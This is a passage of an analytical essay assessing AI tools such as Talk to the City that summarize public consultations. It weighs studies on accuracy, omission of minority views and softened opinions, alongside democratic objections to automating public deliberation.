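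Anno says that sorting that took weeks by hand now takes a day, and Tang says that finding the clusters and divisions in deliberation transcripts used to take senior researchers about a month. Both promote the technology, but their claims about the sorting itself are easy to believe. The surrounding work still takes time. Tokyo published its analysis six weeks after the deadline, and the Recursive Public team had to rewrite its labels.

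These deployments are much weaker evidence of accuracy. Neither Tokyo nor the organizers in Taiwan reported having contributors check the claims drawn from their words, so there is no figure comparable to Michigan's 5% error rate. The totals also don't measure what the wider population thinks, because contributors chose to take part, and people who are busy, content or wary of governments are less likely to do so. Collecting 27,915 opinions rather than 261 submissions doesn't remove that bias.

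It is even harder to judge whether the tool led to better decisions, because no organizer ran the same consultation without it. Tokyo could have made a simple comparison by giving a few officials 500 randomly chosen opinions and asking them to redraw the policy fields. That sample would almost certainly include any theme raised in 2% of the opinions. If the officials had also separated tourism from culture, the comparison would have shown that a few days' reading could produce the same result.

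## What outside experiments and critics say about summarizing opinion with AI

Outside researchers have run larger experiments than the makers did, but they tested summaries by language models in general, not Talk to the City. In most of these experiments, a model read a batch of opinions and wrote a prose summary in one go. Talk to the City instead extracts claims from each response and keeps the quotations, so the results apply to it only in part.

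*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes one of the first attempts to summarize public opinion with AI. The researchers gave Claude the comments and votes from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where about 2,000 of 65,000 residents had taken part. When Claude worked through the comments in batches, it wrote that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", but not what the group wanted. A version that could take in every comment at once was much clearer. It wrote that one group wanted to treat addiction as a health issue and the other favoured harsher sentences for drug users. The researchers judged the summaries themselves and didn't ask the residents.

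### Ratings of 18 models

Two years later, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) did ask people, and on a much larger scale. The study collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, for a total of 3,000. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: how well it captured that opinion (representativeness), how much varied detail it had, how neutral it was, and how suitable it seemed for making policy.

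To test more models than people could rate, the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human responses to predict how a person with a given opinion would score a summary. On the remaining 900 responses, its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. That is mediocre, but better than the next-best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 0.20. DeliberationJudge's ranking of the five original models on representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, which could easily happen by chance with only five models.

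DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models against every opinion in each model's input. GPT-5 Mini came first with 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1, just ahead of GPT-5 and two Claude 4 models. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, came last with 0.550. These scores are roughly 4.0 and 3.4 out of 5 on the scale that people used. Either summarizing opinions is easy enough for a tiny model to do passably, or the judge's scores don't reflect differences that people would notice. I wouldn't rule out the second, since the judge's scores agree only modestly with people's.

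Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger inputs. A more charitable explanation is that the first hundred people already make most of the common points and the next two hundred mostly repeat them. But one reason to consult thousands of people is that one of them may raise a point nobody else has thought of, and leaving that point out of the summary hardly changes an average score. In Talk to the City, the risk of losing such a point lies mainly in the list of topics, because the model extracts claims from one response at a time, so other people's answers can't displace it at that step.

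The models also did better on narrow questions, such as one about tipping, than on an open-ended one about influencers, where opinions were more scattered. The AI Objectives Institute recommends its tool for open-ended discussions, the kind the models handled less well.

### Whether minority views fared worse

For a separate test, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on US tariff policy and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They identified minority views in two ways. One was to ask contributors whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. The other was to look for unusual texts, using embeddings and a measure called the local outlier factor:

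LOF(*x*) = the average, over the 20 opinions *y* nearest to *x*, of density(*y*) / density(*x*)

Density is high where opinions lie close together. A value near 1 means that the area around an opinion is about as dense as the areas around its neighbours, while a value well above 1 means that the opinion is isolated. The software compared people with the same stance on tariffs, or within the same topic on AI, so it picked out those who held a common position for unusual reasons.

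Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap in representativeness was as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For the unusual texts, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random, the gap almost vanished (0.001 to 0.002), so group size can't explain the larger gaps. The largest gap, 0.08, is slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

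Some of these omissions matter more than others. The two minorities overlapped by less than 10%, and many people who felt alone in their view had written something ordinary, such as that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. One of the unusual texts came from somebody who used AI to help ferment kombucha. A national summary can reasonably leave that out, but omitting the only person to notice a flaw in a policy would be a serious loss, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. The experiment also had no summaries written by people, so we can't tell whether a civil servant would have left out fewer minority views.

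### How a cited summary affects its readers

Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, studied the readers of summaries instead. They built VoicesView, which lets residents search public comments from city council meetings. When a user types an issue, a language model drafts an imaginary comment about it, and the software searches for real comments that resemble the draft. In a separate test, this step raised the share of relevant comments among the top six from 49% to 84%. Another model then summarizes ten comments and links each statement in the summary to its source comment and to the video of the speaker.

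In the autumn of 2026, 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle answered a survey, used VoicesView for a median of about seven minutes, and took nearly the same survey a few days later. The share who felt their voice is heard in local decisions rose from 28% to 46%. The share who thought public commenters stand up for issues they care about rose from 49% to 62%. The share who believed commenters can influence the council hardly changed, from 49% to 51%.

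Participants felt more heard after reading what other people had said, even though they had not said anything to their councils and the councils had not changed anything for them. Yan and colleagues connect this to research on procedural justice, in which a chance to speak makes a process seem fairer even if it has no effect on the outcome. The result is encouraging for a city that listens and gets no credit for it, but a city that ignores its residents could get the same benefit. Fourteen participants asked for future tools to cover council decisions and follow-through, and one wrote, "I want to know if public opinion shaped decisions."

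The study had no control group, so some of the change may come from taking the survey twice. This especially affects the rise from 53% to 74% in the share of people who knew their city's rule on what the public may speak about, because the first survey told them the right answer as soon as they responded. Many participants also saw the tool at its best. For the four suggested issues, the researchers had chosen the comments by hand, tidied them and tried to balance the two sides, and about half of the participants have no recorded question of their own. Of the participants, 72% had a degree and only 4% were Republicans, so the results may not hold in a more typical city.

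### What gets lost in compression

Beth Simone Noveck, who teaches public servants how to consult the public, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that every act of compression determines what institutions come to know. A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose 90 people complain about bus fares and ten wheelchair users say they can't board. The summary "Residents want a better bus service" would be accurate, but a council that read only this might cut fares without making the buses accessible.

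In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) credits Talk to the City and similar tools with preserving minority positions, but also warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views and make people sound more united than they were. These claims are hard to reconcile. The article's examples of the problem are hypothetical, and it includes no measurements to support the praise.

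Talk to the City's best defense is its links to quotations, which make an invented opinion easy to expose. The links help much less with omissions, because a reader has no link to follow for a point the report leaves out, such as the Michigan woman's story of the abandoned house.

The 2023 Polis team suggested looking for omissions by having a language model score how well the summary represents each original comment. A human editor would then read only the lowest-scoring comments, perhaps fifty instead of five thousand. The scores will be rough, as DeliberationJudge's were, and the scoring model may miss the same things the summarizer did, but even a rough list would probably have helped in Michigan.

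Weinberg wants a stricter safeguard. Independent tests would check whether a tool protects rare and dissenting contributions as well as human analysts do, and failure would disqualify it from public use. I think human analysts are the right comparison, since they also leave things out. The Michigan review was not such a test because it couldn't detect omissions.

### Softened opinions

Some outside evidence supports Turan and McKenzie's worry that models trained to avoid offence might tone down unpopular opinions. The OpinionsQA dataset compares the opinions language models express with those of 60 US demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and some models trained on human feedback leaned left. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

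However, answering a poll question is a different task from reporting someone else's answer, and a reporter with strong views can still quote people accurately. A test by Yan and colleagues addresses the worry more directly. They asked models to estimate what share of council comments dealt with a given topic, and in one version the prompt included the true figure. On contested topics such as policing, a small model called Qwen3-8B sometimes replaced that figure with its own estimate, based on its prior expectations. This error affected a number, though, rather than the tone of an opinion.

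Quotations help more with softened claims than with omissions, because a softened claim appears right above the speaker's own words. They won't help if the model also picks the mildest quotation or extracts no claim at all. The makers could easily test this by writing pairs of opinions that are equally clear and long, one respectable and the other widely disliked. They could then mix the pairs into a real dataset and count how many opinions of each kind appear in the output with their meaning unchanged.

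### Summaries and taking part

The philosophers Lazar and Manuali would object even to a perfect summary. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and not only for the decisions they produce, so automating them loses something even if the decisions stay the same. For example, a resident who argues with neighbours at a hearing is governing the town with them in a small way, but would only be supplying data by filling in a form for a model to process.

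Lazar and Manuali also argue that people with unequal power and deep moral disagreements need fair and transparent procedures to decide what to do. The losers of an election can accept the result because they know the rule and know that each vote counted once. They would find it much harder to accept a loss that depended on how a model summarized their reasons. Lazar and Manuali therefore want to keep language models out of formal decisions, but see a good use for them in the informal public sphere, where people find information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

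Most uses of Talk to the City are on the informal side of this line. Lawmakers still debate and vote after Silent Cry brings them a report. If a ministry adopted a rule because it topped a report, the model would in effect be counting votes, and claim counts are a poor measure of support. Setting an official agenda, as in Tokyo and Recursive Public, falls in between. An agenda isn't binding, but an issue left off it may never come to a vote.

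The makers can reply that they put voting outside the tool's scope and want AI to "augment rather than automate the policymaking process". They can also point out that no governor would have met everyone who sent Tokyo an idea. Most of those people would otherwise have had their ideas tallied by a clerk or not been asked at all, so they lost little by having a model read their words. The reply is weaker if a city uses the tool to replace a hearing that residents could have attended.

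### Collecting opinions and deliberating

McKenzie herself has explained that a collection of opinions isn't enough, because opinions change and people uncover the values beneath their preferences by discussing their reasons. Talk to the City leaves out such discussion by design, so if someone would have changed their mind after hearing a neighbour's reason, the report still includes their old opinion.

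But the tool can be one step in a process that includes discussion. In Taiwan's AI Assembly, people talked first, and the tool then organized what they had said. Turan and McKenzie point out that a model is fast enough to summarize a discussion while it is happening, so the participants can use the summary themselves.

Dembrane, a Dutch product, already works this way. According to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), people talk in small groups and record themselves on their phones. The software transcribes the conversations and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room. The participants then check and challenge its analysis. A speaker in a transcript on SayIt, an archive of recorded conversations, proposed going further by asking people how they expect to be summarized and training the model on their answers. A group that argues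 over whether a heading is fair has started to deliberate, though correcting a summary isn't the same as persuading one another. As with Tokyo's contributors, the group's views still represent only the people who took part.

### From a list of concerns to goals for AI

Advocates of these tools start from the idea, described in Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation*, that technology has made it much easier to address millions of people than to listen to them. In Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, Turan calls summarization "one of the core pillars" of better democratic inputs, because people need more room than a tweet to explain themselves. Without some way to read long answers from many people, a company that wants to know what the public fears from AI has to rely on polls it wrote itself or on whoever complains the loudest. In their account of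 Recursive Public, Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute call such input a step towards AI that is "aligned with society".

Tang (2026) also says in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* that listening is only the first step. When Taiwan consulted the public on ride-sharing, the proposals that appealed to opposing groups went to a discussion among stakeholders and then to "the slower work of regulation".

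A report can't decide how to act on the opinions it summarizes. If a developer asked 1,000 people how a medical chatbot should behave, 600 might want it to mention every risk, and 400 might want it to stop frightening people with unlikely ones. A good report would list both concerns with the reasons for each. The developer would still have to choose a default, and the count wouldn't settle the matter, since most of the people who are ill might be among the 400. The developer could reasonably follow the majority, give patients extra weight or let each user decide, and choosing among these options is a political decision.

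Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that an AI system must optimize for something, whereas democracy lets a disagreement continue so that the losing side can try again. This contrast is a little too stark, because developers can revise a model or offer settings. But somebody still has to pick the default and decide when to reopen the question.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes how experts, patients and advocates spent 20 years developing the rules for allocating donated kidneys. After numerous rounds of feedback, they arrived at an algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the result. Software like Talk to the City could have shortened the reading in each round, but people would still have had to decide how many years of expected life should outweigh a longer wait for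 a kidney.

When OpenAI funded Recursive Public, it kept the final say over decisions. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* quotes OpenAI's call for proposals, which described such experiments as "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions". A company could go further without giving up the final say. Before a consultation, it could promise to publish which concerns it will act on, which it rejects, and why. Tokyo replied to the few comments it received on its finished draft. Merging duplicate claims could make replying practical in a consultation of thousands of people, because the company would need to answer each claim only once.
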